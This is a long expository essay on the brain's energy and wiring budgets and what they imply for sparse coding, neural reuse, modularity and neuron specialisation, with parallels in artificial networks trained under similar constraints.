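The cortex gets about 3.4 × 10²¹ molecules of ATP a minute from glucose, and roughly half of that powers the ion pumps. Maintaining resting potentials takes 1.3 × 10²¹, which leaves about 0.4 × 10²¹ to reverse the ion movements that spikes cause. Divided among 19 billion neurons, that is enough for an average of 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, or one spike every six seconds.

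Neurons engaged in a task fire much faster. Lennie took ten spikes in 200 milliseconds, or 50 per second, as a strong signal. At that rate, the cortex has enough energy for one neuron in 312 (about 0.3%) to be active at a time, and only if all the others are silent.

This estimate is sensitive to error because it is what remains after a large subtraction. If the pumps use 40% of the cortex's energy instead of 50%, the sustainable rate falls to 0.02 spikes per second, and if they use 60% it rises to 0.30. When Lennie combined several extreme assumptions that all tend to raise the rate, he got 0.94 spikes per second, which would allow about one neuron in 53, or nearly 2%, to signal strongly. "Well under 1%" is his best estimate, but the true share could be higher.

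Lennie's estimate of the energy used per spike also rests on the old squid figure. If the correction by Howarth and colleagues holds for human neurons, a spike uses nearly 30% less energy and the limit rises to about one neuron in 230, still under half a per cent. Zhou and colleagues estimate a higher average firing rate of around one spike per second, using a rough whole-brain calculation that assumes 10 watts for spiking.

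The limit applies to the cortex as a whole, and individual areas can exceed it for a time. Glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about 50% when a person goes from darkness to a flickering pattern. Lennie calculates that this would allow between one in 63 and one in 25 of the neurons there to signal strongly. Since the brain's total consumption hardly changes with mental activity, he infers that the cortex must shift energy between areas as tasks change. He suggests that selective attention exists partly for this reason.

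None of this shows how many tasks each neuron serves. A cortex of only specialised neurons could stay within the limit if only a few of them were needed at any moment, and a cortex in which every neuron had many uses could too.

### What an extra neuron costs

If only firing used energy, a brain could add silent neurons without using more. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) compares glucose use with neuron counts in mice, rats, squirrels, macaques, baboons and humans. From mouse to human, the number of neurons rises about 1,200-fold, from 71 million to 86 billion, and the brain's glucose use rises by nearly the same factor. Glucose use per neuron varies only 1.4-fold across the six species, with no trend by brain size. On this evidence, the human brain uses so much energy because it has so many neurons.

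A billion neurons need about 6 kilocalories a day on average, which comes to 516 for a human brain. But a cortical neuron uses 10 to 20 times as much glucose as a cerebellar one, and about 80% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum.

These figures make it possible to put a rough price on building a circuit instead of reusing one. At Herculano-Houzel's rate for the cortex, 100 million extra neurons would need about 1.6 kilocalories a day, or 0.3% of the human brain's budget. But her averages include the cost of firing, and a spare circuit might be idle most of the time. By Lennie's figures for human cortex, only about 15% of energy use depends on spikes, so an idle circuit would still cost about 85% as much as an average one. By the rodent budget, it would cost about 40% as much. Either way, spare neurons are far from free, which is a point in favour of reuse. (Anderson and the philosopher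 Peter Carruthers disagree about this argument.)

The two sets of estimates also fit together. Lennie calculates that a human cortical neuron needs 2.6 times as much energy as a rat's to maintain its resting potential. If the total per neuron is about the same in both species, the human neuron has less left for firing. The fit is loose, however, because cerebellar neurons dominate the whole-brain averages, and Herculano-Houzel's estimates for the cortex alone vary more between species.

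### The most efficient fraction of active neurons

An example from Attwell and Laughlin shows that using fewer neurons saves energy on upkeep but takes more energy for activity. Suppose a group of neurons has to signal which of 100 conditions holds, and only one holds at a time. With a separate neuron for each condition, the brain needs 100 neurons, of which one is active. If two neurons are active for each condition, 15 are enough, because there are 105 ways to choose two out of 15. With three active, ten are enough.

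If maintaining a neuron takes one unit of energy and activity adds one more for each active neuron, the three codes use 101, 17 and 13 units, so the code with the fewest neurons uses the least energy. Attwell and Laughlin's budget implies that firing at 40 spikes a second adds 64 units per active neuron. The codes then use 164, 143 and 202 units, so the 15-neuron code uses the least energy and the ten-neuron code uses the most. The code with one neuron per condition uses the least of the three only if activity adds more than 85 units per active neuron.

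Levy and Baxter (1996), in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes*, treated the problem in general. Take *N* neurons, each either active or silent, and let *p* be the fraction that is active. The number of possible patterns is the number of ways to choose *pN* neurons out of *N*. For large *N*, its logarithm to base 2, which is the information in bits that one pattern can carry, is close to *N* × *H*(*p*), where

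*H*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

If a silent neuron costs one unit and an active one costs *r* units, the whole group costs *N*(1 + (*r* − 1)*p*). Information per unit of energy is therefore

*H*(*p*) / (1 + (*r* − 1)*p*)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to *p* is zero, which gives

(1 + (*r* − 1)*p*) log((1 − *p*)/*p*) = (*r* − 1)*H*(*p*)

After writing out *H*(*p*), the terms with *p* log *p* cancel. What remains is *r* log(1 − *p*) = log *p*, or

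*p* = (1 − *p*)^*r*

The table applies this rule to a group of neurons that must carry 100 bits. The last column gives the energy needed to carry the same information with 100 neurons, half of them active.

| Cost of an active neuron (*r*) | Best active fraction (*p*) | Neurons needed | Active neurons | Energy used | Energy with half active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
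| 10 | 0.165 | 155 | 26 | 385 | 550 |
| 100 | 0.033 | 474 | 16 | 2,040 | 5,050 |

When firing uses a lot of energy, the efficient code has nearly five times as many neurons as the dense one and uses less than half the energy. Limited energy for firing therefore favours using more neurons to carry the same information, whereas an artificial network with limited width has fewer units than features.

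Higher upkeep has the opposite effect. Suppose activity adds 99 units of energy use and upkeep rises from one unit to 11. An active neuron then uses 110 units and a silent one 11, so *r* falls from 100 to 10, and the efficient code needs 155 neurons instead of 474. *Communication in Neuronal Networks* (Laughlin and Sejnowski, 2003) describes the same choice. It is better to spread a few signals over many cells when signalling takes a lot of energy, but to use few cells and keep them all busy when maintaining the cells does. In the rule for on-or-off neurons, "busy" means active half the time, because a neuron that is always active carries no information.

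The derivation assumes that there is no noise, that other neurons can read any pattern, and that the number of neurons can change. If the number is fixed and energy is plentiful, a group carries the most information with half its neurons active. Levy and Baxter showed that limited energy also favours quiet neurons when their activity is graded rather than simply on or off.

### How expensive is activity in real cortex?

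Published estimates of the best active fraction range from about 1% to 40%. Most of the disagreement is about *r*, the ratio of an active neuron's energy use to a resting neuron's. Lennie calculates that a strong signal of ten spikes in 200 milliseconds uses more than 100 times as much energy as maintaining the resting potential for the same time, which gives a best fraction of about 3%. Attwell and Laughlin consider neurons that fire four times a second when active, and get about 15%.

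*The Relationship between Sparseness and Energy Consumption of Neural Networks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the highest estimate of the best fraction of active neurons, 30% to 40%. It uses Attwell and Laughlin's energy figures and rates of three to four spikes a second, but assumes ten glial cells for every neuron, which makes upkeep much larger. With about one glial cell per neuron, as in the other budgets, the same calculation gives roughly 20% to 23%. The rest of the gap comes mainly from different definitions of an active neuron. A brain that has to signal quickly needs high firing rates, which raise *r* and make a sparser code efficient.

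Lennie's 3% is also ten times the 0.3% that he thinks the cortex can sustain. He concludes that if 3% of neurons were strongly active in each working area, less than a tenth of the cortex could be working at once. The efficiency rule may therefore describe a single area during a task, but it does not describe the whole cortex. At *r* = 100, an efficient population uses 77% of its energy for activity, while Lennie estimates that spikes use about 15% of the cortex's energy. Most of the cortex's energy goes to the upkeep of neurons that are not taking part in the current message, and this is the part that reuse could reduce.

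### Areas with many more neurons than inputs

Some brain areas have far more neurons than inputs, as the rule predicts when activity uses a lot of energy. The primary visual cortex (V1) of primates has over a hundred times as many neurons as the part of the thalamus that relays signals to it from the eyes. In fruit flies, about 50 types of smell channel send signals to about 2,000 neurons in each mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells. *Binary Sparse Codes* (Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert, 2026) cites recordings of sparse activity in V1 and in a higher visual area, and evidence that simpler organisms also use sparse codes.

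But saving energy probably explains only part of this expansion. With *r* at 100, the efficient code has about five neurons for each one in a dense code. A hundred would be efficient only if an active neuron used roughly 8,000 times as much energy as a silent one. This comparison is crude, since an input fibre with a graded firing rate can carry more than one bit at a time. Another likely cause of the expansion is that V1 does more than pass on its input. Its neurons respond to edges and directions of movement, which the next areas would otherwise have to compute.

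The cerebellum fits the energy argument even less well. Its granule cells, tiny neurons with about four inputs each, outnumber the output neurons (Purkinje cells) by 274 to one. Howarth and colleagues describe the granule cells' output as a sparse code. A Purkinje cell uses 62 times as much energy as a granule cell, but granule cells are so numerous that together they use 67% of the signalling energy in the cerebellar cortex. They use 71% of that energy to maintain their resting potentials, mostly along thin axons about 4.5 millimetres long.

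A silent granule cell therefore uses a substantial amount of energy compared with a firing one. At the assumed average of three spikes per second, activity adds only about 40% to the cell's resting energy use. This makes *r* about 1.4, for which the efficient code would have 44% of the cells active. Even if an active cell fires 50 times a second, *r* is only about 8 and the most efficient fraction about 19%. These figures are rough because nobody has a good measurement of the average firing rate of granule cells. But they suggest that the cerebellum can sustain so many granule cells because each is small, not because silent ones use almost no energy.

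Sparse codes can also increase how much a network remembers. Ramos and colleagues describe a classic model in which a network stores pairs of patterns by strengthening connections between units that are active together. If patterns have many active units, they overlap and corrupt one another. The network stores the most when the number of active units is about the base-2 logarithm of the total, or about 20 for a million units. A large layer with few active units would therefore be useful for learning even if energy were unlimited.

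### Sparse coding without upkeep

Bruno Olshausen and David Field's sparse coding model (1996) shows what happens when only activity has a cost. It represents a small patch of an image, *x*, as a combination of patterns from a dictionary *D*, with the amounts in a list *z*. Training looks for the dictionary and the lists that minimise

‖*x* − *Dz*‖² + *λ* Σ|*z*ᵢ|

The first term measures the error in rebuilding the patch. The second penalizes activity, with a weight *λ* that the researcher chooses. An extra pattern in the dictionary adds no penalty unless it is active, so the dictionary can be *overcomplete*, with more patterns than the patch has pixels. When the dictionary is trained on photographs of natural scenes, its patterns become small edge detectors at various angles, much like the simple cells of V1.

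This is good evidence that a sparse code suits natural images and that V1 uses something like one. It is weaker evidence that energy scarcity is the reason, because *λ* is not a measurement of the energy neurons use. Field had already argued for sparse codes from the structure of natural images, in which edges are common but any particular edge is usually absent.

The ℓ1 penalty is also only a rough model of the energy neurons use. It treats ten neurons with an activity of 1 the same as one neuron with an activity of 10. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* (2023) argues that this would be efficient if only the number of spikes mattered. However, it cites an estimate that communication uses 35 times as much energy as computation in human cortex, so it favours codes with a few highly active neurons.

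Sparse autoencoders are closely related to this method, and V1 resembles their long lists of mostly inactive features more than the narrow layers they take as input. The optic nerve, where far fewer fibres have to carry the image, might be a better place to look for any counterpart to superposition in the visual system.

### Sparse neurons are not necessarily specialised

In a sparse code, few neurons are active at a time, but each neuron may respond to many things. In the 15-neuron code for 100 conditions, two neurons (13%) are active at a time, and each neuron belongs to 14 of the 105 possible pairs. Conditions that share a neuron need not have anything in common.

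Levy and Baxter's rule gives no reason to expect specialised neurons either. It depends on how many neurons are active and how much energy they use, not on what any of them represents. If someone randomly reassigned the activity patterns to different stimuli, the code would carry as much information and use as much energy as before, but a neuron that used to respond only to faces might now respond to an arbitrary mixture of things.

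A neuron that responds to a combination of variables can be quieter than one that responds to a single variable. Suppose a light is red on 20% of trials and, independently, an animal has to answer with its left paw on 20%. A neuron that signals the red light is active on 20% of trials. A neuron that fires only when the light is red *and* the answer is left is active on 4%. Pressure to save energy could therefore favour a neuron with mixed selectivity over a specialised one, depending on which variables the rest of the brain has to read out and how often they occur together.

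## Does saving wire favour reuse or separation?

A neuron that fires only when a light is red and the answer is "left" needs input from circuits for both vision and movement. Levy and Baxter's efficiency rule doesn't account for this wiring. A cell has to build its axon and keep the membrane charged along its whole length. A longer axon also takes up more space, and signals take longer to travel along it.

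If two distant functions use the same circuit, at least one of them needs long connections to reach it. Giving each function its own circuit close by keeps the connections short, but the brain then has to maintain more neurons.

### How economical is the layout of the cortex?

*Global Optimization of Cerebral Cortex Layout* (Cherniak, Mokhtarzada and colleagues, 2002) tested whether cortical areas are placed to keep their connections short. It held the known connections fixed and compared the real layout with others in which the areas swapped places. For *n* areas there are *n*! layouts, so an exhaustive search is possible only for small systems. Cherniak's group had already done one for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, mostly in clusters called ganglia.

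Connection lengths in the cortex are mostly unknown, so the researchers counted the pairs of connected areas that don't touch. In the worm, this count explained only 5% of the variation in wire length across 100,000 random layouts. But the few layouts with the lowest counts also used very little wire, so the count is a reasonable stand-in for wire length when layouts are close to the optimum.

| System | What they measured | Alternatives they compared | Alternatives better than the real layout |
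| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roundworm, 11 components | Wire length | All 39.9 million | None |
| Macaque, 17 visual areas | Connected areas that don't touch | 1 billion at random | Fewer than one in a million |
| Cat, 39 sensory areas | Connected areas that don't touch | 300 billion at random | None |

The cat result is weaker than it looks. There are about 10⁴⁶ ways to arrange 39 areas. Even if 10³⁴ of them, or one in a trillion, were better than the real one, a sample of 300 billion would probably miss them all. A genetic algorithm, which makes new layouts from the best ones so far, quickly found better ones.

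Cherniak and colleagues reply that these are only 39 of the cat's 57 areas, and that part of an optimal layout need not be optimal by itself. Suppose components A, B and C stand in a row that starts at a wall. A and B each connect to the wall, and B connects to C. The order A, B, C needs 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 units of wire, which is the minimum. The order B, C, A would shorten the connections of B and C from three units to two, but it would lengthen A's connection from one unit to three, raising the total to five. The worm fits this pattern. When the researchers considered only four of its components, about 8% of the possible arrangements were better than the real one, and this share fell to zero as they added the rest.

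All these tests rearrange the brain's areas but keep the connections fixed. They can show that the areas are placed economically, given their connections, but not that the brain has few long connections or that each function has its own compact group of areas. In both the macaque and the cat, most connections run between areas that don't touch.

The brain also has more wire than it needs. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (Mészáros, Knight and colleagues, 2025) cites Kaiser and Hilgetag's (2006) finding that the wiring cost of real nervous systems is above the minimum that rearrangement could achieve, though far below the maximum. The usual explanation is that a few long connections let signals cross the brain in few steps. Many of these meet at hubs, which are regions with unusually many connections. Hubs help distant areas work together, but they use a lot of wire and energy,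 which may make them especially vulnerable to disorders such as Alzheimer's disease. Hubs may also let reuse save wire, because a new function could use their existing long connections instead of requiring new ones.

### Anderson's argument from scattered functions

If saving wire were all that mattered, each new function should get a compact group of dedicated circuits. Cherniak's group therefore predicted that areas that are active together would tend to be neighbours. Anderson compared how widely the active regions were scattered in eight kinds of task, and found that the prediction fits some functions much better than others. The regions active in language tasks were the most scattered, followed in order by those for reasoning, memory, emotion, mental imagery, visual perception, action and attention.

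Only some of these differences were statistically significant. Language was more scattered than visual perception, action and attention, and attention was less scattered than the first five. The order in the middle could be due to chance. Still, language evolved late, and its regions lie further apart than those for seeing or moving.

Anderson infers from this that local circuits have fixed workings. If any patch of cortex could learn any operation, a new function could recruit neighbouring patches and save wire. Late functions don't do this, so some circuits must do something that nearby ones can't easily learn, which makes them worth the extra wire. In support, he reports that different kinds of task use many of the same regions, but in different combinations.

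Research on reading supports the idea of fixed workings. People haven't been reading long enough for evolution to have built a circuit for it, yet Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen, whose work Anderson reviews, point out that the region that recognises written words is in the same place in readers of different languages and scripts. We would have less reason to expect this if patches of cortex were interchangeable.

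But scatter could have causes other than fixed workings. A conversation involves hearing, memory and control of the mouth, and the areas for these are far apart whether or not language borrows any older operation. Anderson's data come from experiments that subtract activity during a control task, which should remove much of this scatter, but he says such controls usually, but not always, work. A category that covers more varied tasks would also look more scattered. Because the imaging results pool many people, some of the "language" regions may belong to the neighbouring network for demanding tasks, as in Broca's area.

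The link with evolutionary age is also uncertain. Anderson's theory predicts that older regions should have more uses. There is little agreement on which regions are older, so he assumed that those further back in the brain are, which he calls an oversimplification. Regions further back were active in more tasks (a correlation of −0.41 with position) and in more kinds of task (−0.31), so position accounts for about 17% and 10% of the variation in these two measures. On the traditional view, regions further back should have fewer uses, because the visual areas at the back are the most specialised.

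Anderson gives four reasons why reuse is still compatible with an economical layout:

1. Wire is not the only cost, and reuse also keeps down the brain's total neural mass.
2. A layout that is optimal as a whole will usually have parts that are not, like B and C in the example. The regions that serve language could be such a part.
3. These parts need not all fall short by the same amount.
4. Reuse predicts which parts should fall short most. Evolution has had less time to move the components of recent functions closer together, so these should have the least economical layouts.

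Only the first of these identifies something that reuse saves. The second and third remove an apparent contradiction, and the fourth is a prediction that researchers could test by comparing the layout of each function's regions with the function's age. Anderson also somewhat overstates the layout evidence. He writes that Cherniak's group examined all 57 areas of the cat's cortex, but their tests covered at most 40.

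### Fewer systems or more compact ones?

Peter Carruthers also expects brain systems to share parts, but for a different reason. In a 2006 passage that Anderson quotes, he argues that if saving energy were the main consideration, the brain should have as few systems as possible. But evolution must also be able to change one function without disturbing the others, which requires separate systems. He therefore predicts many systems that share parts wherever this doesn't lose too much efficiency, and he cites Anderson's theory as evidence.

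Anderson makes two objections to this argument. The first is that saving energy favours compact systems, but not necessarily fewer systems. The second is that systems built from shared parts can't be changed separately. Carruthers compares the mind to a hi-fi, whose owner can replace the speakers and keep the tape deck. Anderson thinks a brain with widespread reuse is more like a boom-box, in which the radio and the tape player share chips and a change that improves one may alter the other. He cites experiments by Glenberg and colleagues in which training a movement affected how people processed language.

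Carruthers and Anderson seem to have different uses of energy in mind. For Carruthers, having fewer systems saves energy on upkeep, while for Anderson, having more compact systems saves energy on wiring. The energy budgets support Carruthers on upkeep, because even idle neurons use a lot of energy. Anderson's own first reason also assumes that extra neurons use a lot of energy, so his objection is best read as a reminder that wiring uses energy too. Sharing a circuit saves energy only if a second copy would use more than long connections to the first, and the passages in question give no figure for either.

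The second objection is too strong if it means that any sharing rules out separate change. Two functions that each use ten circuits and share two of them can still change independently in the other eight. Carruthers allows for this when he writes that independence depends on how many parts the systems share. The disagreement is therefore about how much they share, and Anderson's imaging data suggest that they share a lot.

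Carruthers has another argument for separate systems that doesn't depend on energy. He takes it from Herbert Simon, who compared two watchmakers. One builds small sub-assemblies first and loses little work when interrupted, while the other assembles each watch in one go and has to start again. Anderson replies that this explains how a complex system first arises better than how it develops later. Evolution can produce new combinations of existing circuits until one does something useful, without anyone having to think of a new use for a known circuit.

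### Networks in which distance has a cost

An ordinary layer of an artificial network has no penalty for long connections. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) points out that two units in a layer can swap places, together with their connections, without changing the loss or the usual penalties on weights. The positions of features in the layer below therefore don't affect how easily a unit can combine them.

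Economical wiring doesn't seem to help a network that has no limit on wire. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) tested two restrictions on the connections within a layer. Units could connect only within their own module, a group with similar inputs, or were arranged in a ring and could connect only to nearby units. Neither restriction changed performance. The paper explains that such patterns are efficient when wire is limited, which it wasn't in these networks.

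Liu, Gan and Tegmark added the missing cost. In their method, brain-inspired modular training, each unit has a position in space, and training minimises

prediction error + *λ* Σ (length of connection × absolute value of its weight)

where *λ* sets the price of wire. From time to time, the program also swaps two units in a layer if this shortens the connections.

One test network had to compute two formulas with no inputs in common, (*x*₁ + *x*₃)³ and *x*₂² + sin(π*x*₄). It split into two separate modules. Another had to compute *x*₁², *x*₁² + *x*₂² and *x*₁² + *x*₂² + *x*₃². It calculated each square once, in a layer with only three active neurons, and used the results for all the outputs that needed them. So the penalty separated unrelated functions but kept a shared circuit when several outputs needed the same calculation. This is closer to neural reuse than to superposition. However,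 these networks had more neurons than they needed, so they were under no pressure to use superposition to make up for a lack of width.

The penalty also doesn't always reduce a task to one circuit. A network that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59 developed three parallel modules, which Liu, Gan and Tegmark compare to voters. Removing any one of them cut the network's accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. This fits Anderson's remark that economy favours compact systems but not necessarily fewer of them.

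Separate modules also did not always consist of specialised neurons. In a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, several neurons were related to the number the task depended on, but no single neuron was enough to determine it, and pairs of neurons encoded it together.

Saving wire usually made the networks slightly less accurate. On images of handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98.0%. For the formulas with shared squares, the error was about eight times as large, though still below 0.0001. These networks are all small, and the method may not work in large ones.

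### Shared subtasks and mixed neurons

The formulas are too simple to show much about a brain that performs many tasks. *Growing Brains* (Liu, Khona and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to a network that learned 20 tasks based on experiments with rodents and monkeys. Its 400 hidden neurons were arranged on a square grid, and about 100 of them performed most of the computation after training.

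The researchers grouped these neurons by the tasks in which their activity varied. Neurons in the same group tended to be neighbours on the grid, far more than when the neurons were randomly shuffled. A plain penalty on weights, which ignores distance, did not produce this clustering. In a harder set of 84 tasks, the distance penalty again brought similar neurons together.

The tasks share subtasks, and the best solution is to give each subtask a cluster of neurons and use that cluster in every task that needs it. In Anderson's terms, each cluster would have one working and several uses. The sharing comes from the tasks, since earlier networks without a distance penalty also formed groups by function. The penalty determines where the groups are. Most of the strong connections were short, but a second peak at longer distances probably reflects connections between clusters.

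This makes local clusters and widespread reuse look compatible, but it doesn't reproduce Anderson's main finding. The network learned all its tasks together, and any unit could take on any operation, so there were no old circuits in inconvenient places. A closer test would train a network on some tasks, fix those circuits, and then add a new task to see whether the network reused scattered circuits or built a compact new one.

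A distance penalty can also leave several variables mixed within each neuron. Achterberg and colleagues (2023) trained *spatially embedded recurrent neural networks*, in which 100 neurons had positions in a three-dimensional box and fed their activity back into the same layer. Each network received a goal on a small grid, held it during a delay, and then selected which of two options was closer to it. The penalty multiplied each weight by the length of the connection and by a measure of how easily signals could pass between the two neurons through the whole network. *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* (Sheeran, Ham and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and extends it.

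These networks became more modular than networks with a plain weight penalty, but their neurons had mixed selectivity. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) reports that such networks still performed their tasks well.

The mixing may have arisen partly because the set-up that Sheeran and colleagues describe penalised distance only for connections between hidden neurons. Every hidden neuron received the inputs and contributed to the output, so each could get information about the goal and both options without long connections. In a brain, the axons that bring in this information also use resources.

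Sheeran and colleagues also trained networks of spiking neurons to recognise spoken digits, and these became more modular too, so the effect is not limited to one task or one type of neuron. But distance may not be the only cause, because the main experiments combined the distance penalty with the communication penalty. Networks with only a plain weight penalty also became more modular during training, though less so.

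Another study, *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, suggests that networks give up some of the wiring savings as they learn. The researchers arranged a network's units like the regions of a human brain and trained the network on a cognitive task. Its wiring first came to reflect the geometry, but this partly reversed as the network learned the task.

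Wiring cost has these effects only when space is also limited. Mészáros and colleagues point out that if the neurons in Achterberg's networks could move, they would probably all gather in the centre. Every connection would then be short, so wiring cost would no longer favour modules. Real neurons can't all gather in one place because each takes up room.

In their own networks, Mészáros and colleagues let neurons move and penalised long connections. Longer connections also delayed signals more, and the networks could use these delays to recognise spoken digits. The stronger the penalty, the more modular but less accurate the networks became. Neurons with similar inputs ended up close together, but it was unclear what each cluster did. The researchers did not expect individual neurons to specialise in particular inputs, because the network had to compress 700 input channels into 128 neurons.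 If they are right, a shortage of neurons can keep functions mixed within each neuron even when saving wire separates groups of neurons in space.

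## When does an energy cost make a neuron carry one variable rather than several?

When neurons are plentiful, an energy cost can give each variable its own neurons. Levy and Baxter's rule can't predict this because it doesn't include what the neurons represent. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) considers both what neurons represent and the fact that they can't fire at a negative rate.

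### The model

A population of neurons represents a few variables, such as an animal's position and its distance from an object. Each neuron's firing rate is a weighted sum of the variables plus a constant *baseline*. For two variables,

*z* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + *b*

No firing rate may be negative, and a linear readout must recover every variable exactly. Of all the populations that meet these two requirements, the best is the one with the lowest value of

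average of Σ*z*² + *λ* Σ(weight)²

The first sum runs over the neurons and the second over all input and output weights. *λ* sets how heavily weights are penalized relative to activity. Without a penalty on weights, a network could shrink its firing rates almost to zero and compensate with very large output weights.

If firing rates could be negative, specialised neurons would have no advantage, because rotating the population's activity, as in the earlier example of two features turned by 45 degrees, would leave the total squared activity and squared weights unchanged. But real neurons need a baseline high enough to keep their lowest rate at zero or above, and rotation can change how high that baseline has to be.

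### A worked example with two variables

Suppose that two variables each range from −1 to 1, have an average of zero and are uncorrelated. A mixed neuron that carries both with weights of 1 has an average squared firing rate of

average of (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *b*)² = average of *s*₁² + average of *s*₂² + *b*²

Two specialised neurons, with rates *s*₁ + *b*₁ and *s*₂ + *b*₂, together use energy equal to the same two averages plus *b*₁² + *b*₂². The averages cancel, so the mixed neuron saves energy only if *b*² is less than *b*₁² + *b*₂².

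Each specialised neuron needs a baseline of 1, so the two together need 2. The mixed neuron's baseline depends on the minimum of *s*₁ + *s*₂.

| Lowest value of *s*₁ + *s*₂ | Baseline of the mixed neuron | Mixed neuron pays | Two specialised neurons pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 (both can be at their minimum together) | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| −√2, about −1.41 | √2 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last row applies, for instance, if only one of the variables is nonzero at a time. The data could consist of four equally common cases: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each variable still ranges from −1 to 1 and the two are still uncorrelated, but their sum never falls below −1.

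One mixed neuron can't replace two specialised ones, because no readout can recover two variables from one number. A mixed population therefore needs a neuron for the sum, (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2, and another for the difference, (*s*₁ − *s*₂)/√2, each with its own baseline. In the four-case data, each needs a baseline of 1/√2, so their baseline energy is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, against 2 for specialised neurons. If all combinations of values occur, each mixed neuron needs a baseline of √2, and their baseline energy rises to 4. Both populations have two neurons for two variables, so this kind of mixing is not superposition.

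When variables are independent, every combination of their possible values can occur, including the one in which both are at their minimum. Whittington and colleagues used this to prove that independent variables get specialised neurons. For variables that range from −*a* to *a*, and for a fixed total variance of the firing rates, the population's average squared activity is

constant + *a*² Σ |*w*ₖ||*w*ₗ|

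where the sum runs over all neurons and, within each neuron, over all pairs of different variables *k* and *l*. Any two variables that share a neuron add to the cost, and the sum is zero only if no neuron carries more than one.

### The range of the variables decides

The argument does not require the variables to be independent, because the baseline depends only on which extreme combinations of their values occur, not on how often. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) turns this into an exact condition for any finite dataset.

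Whether neurons should specialise depends on the shape of the data when plotted with one axis for each variable. If the points occupy every corner of their surrounding rectangle, the best population consists of specialised neurons, however strongly the variables are correlated. If a large enough corner is missing, some neurons should mix variables. Two variables could be almost equal 99% of the time and still get separate neurons, as long as each extreme value of one sometimes occurs with each extreme value of the other.

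The exact boundary between the two outcomes is an ellipse. First shift each variable so that its average is zero, and if necessary reverse its sign so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. (A neuron can signal a variable or its negative, and this choice gives it the smaller baseline.) Then build a matrix *F*. Its diagonal entries are the squared minimum values of the variables, and its other entries are the covariances with their signs reversed. The ellipse is the set of points *y* for which

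*y*ᵀ*F*⁻¹*y* = 1

Neurons specialise if and only if this ellipse lies inside the convex hull of the data, which is the shape a rubber band makes when stretched around the points. The same rule applies in higher dimensions when there are more than two variables. If *F* has both positive and negative eigenvalues, the set extends without limit, so no data can enclose it and the best population is mixed.

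In the worked example, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1, and a square with corners at (±1, ±1) encloses it. The four-case data form a diamond whose corners lie on the circle, so parts of the circle extend outside the diamond and mixing is better. As a diagonal cut removes more of the square's lower left corner, it first touches the circle at *s*₁ + *s*₂ = −√2, the break-even value in the table. Correlation tilts and narrows the ellipse, but the ellipse never reaches further along an axis than the variable's minimum, so a full rectangle always encloses it.

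This condition doesn't depend on the strength of the energy penalty, *λ*. Changing *λ* may change how strongly neurons fire, but not whether they specialise, so it is hard to use the model as evidence that scarcer energy leads to either more sharing or less.

There is an exception when the readout doesn't have to be perfect. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network on the four corners of a square, one of which appeared only 1% of the time. With a high penalty on errors, the neurons specialised. With a lower penalty, the network made an error on the rare corner and its neurons mixed the variables. A brain under more pressure to save energy might likewise stop representing rare combinations and mix variables that it had kept apart.

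The result also depends partly on squaring the firing rates. If the energy cost is proportional to the rate, as in a simple count of spikes, the mixed neuron with a baseline of 2 and the two specialised neurons with baselines of 1 have the same average activity. The proof by Dorrell and colleagues then guarantees only that specialised neurons need no more activity than mixed ones. Whittington and Dorrell (2026) acknowledge in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that the brain's actual penalty is unknown. They also mention that baseline firing may protect neurons from a build-up of ions, so it may not simply waste energy.

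### Tests in artificial networks

Whittington and colleagues first trained small linear networks on inputs that mixed six independent variables together. With all the constraints in place, the network divided into separate parts, one for each variable, but removing any one constraint left neurons that each responded to several variables. Replacing the constraints with a penalty that favours sparse activity didn't separate the variables, so specialisation here doesn't come simply from keeping most neurons silent.

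When Whittington and colleagues cubed the inputs to deeper networks with ReLU units, so that the networks had to undo a nonlinear change, early layers had mixed neurons and later layers had specialised ones. The researchers suggest that the early layers can't be linear in the variables while still computing them.

Dorrell and colleagues tested the condition on range with a task loosely based on the visual system, which has separate pathways for what an object is and where it is. Each input was a 9 × 9 image with one bright pixel. The network had to report which of nine regions contained the pixel ("where") and the pixel's position within that region ("what"). It had 25 hidden neurons for these two variables.

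When all 81 combinations were equally common, networks with nonnegative activity and penalties on activity and weights developed separate groups of neurons for "what" and "where". In networks without these constraints, individual neurons responded to both. The researchers then changed the data in three ways:

- They removed combinations from one corner, such as low values of "what" together with low values of "where". Losing a single combination had little effect, but losing more produced mixed neurons.
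- They removed combinations along the diagonals, starting from the middle. Even when this reached the outermost combination in each corner, the neurons stayed specialised.
- They repeated combinations along a diagonal, which made "what" and "where" correlated but left every combination in the data. This caused less mixing than removing a corner, even when both changes made the two variables equally informative about each other.

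This is good evidence that range matters more than independence, because the comparison holds the amount of statistical dependence fixed. The same pattern appeared in a nonlinear network that had to reproduce three variables, and in one that compressed 12,288 computer-generated images with six underlying factors. The image network used a different method, which restricted each unit to ten possible values. Still, the researchers built the energy penalty into all these networks, so the results can't show that brains are under the same pressure.

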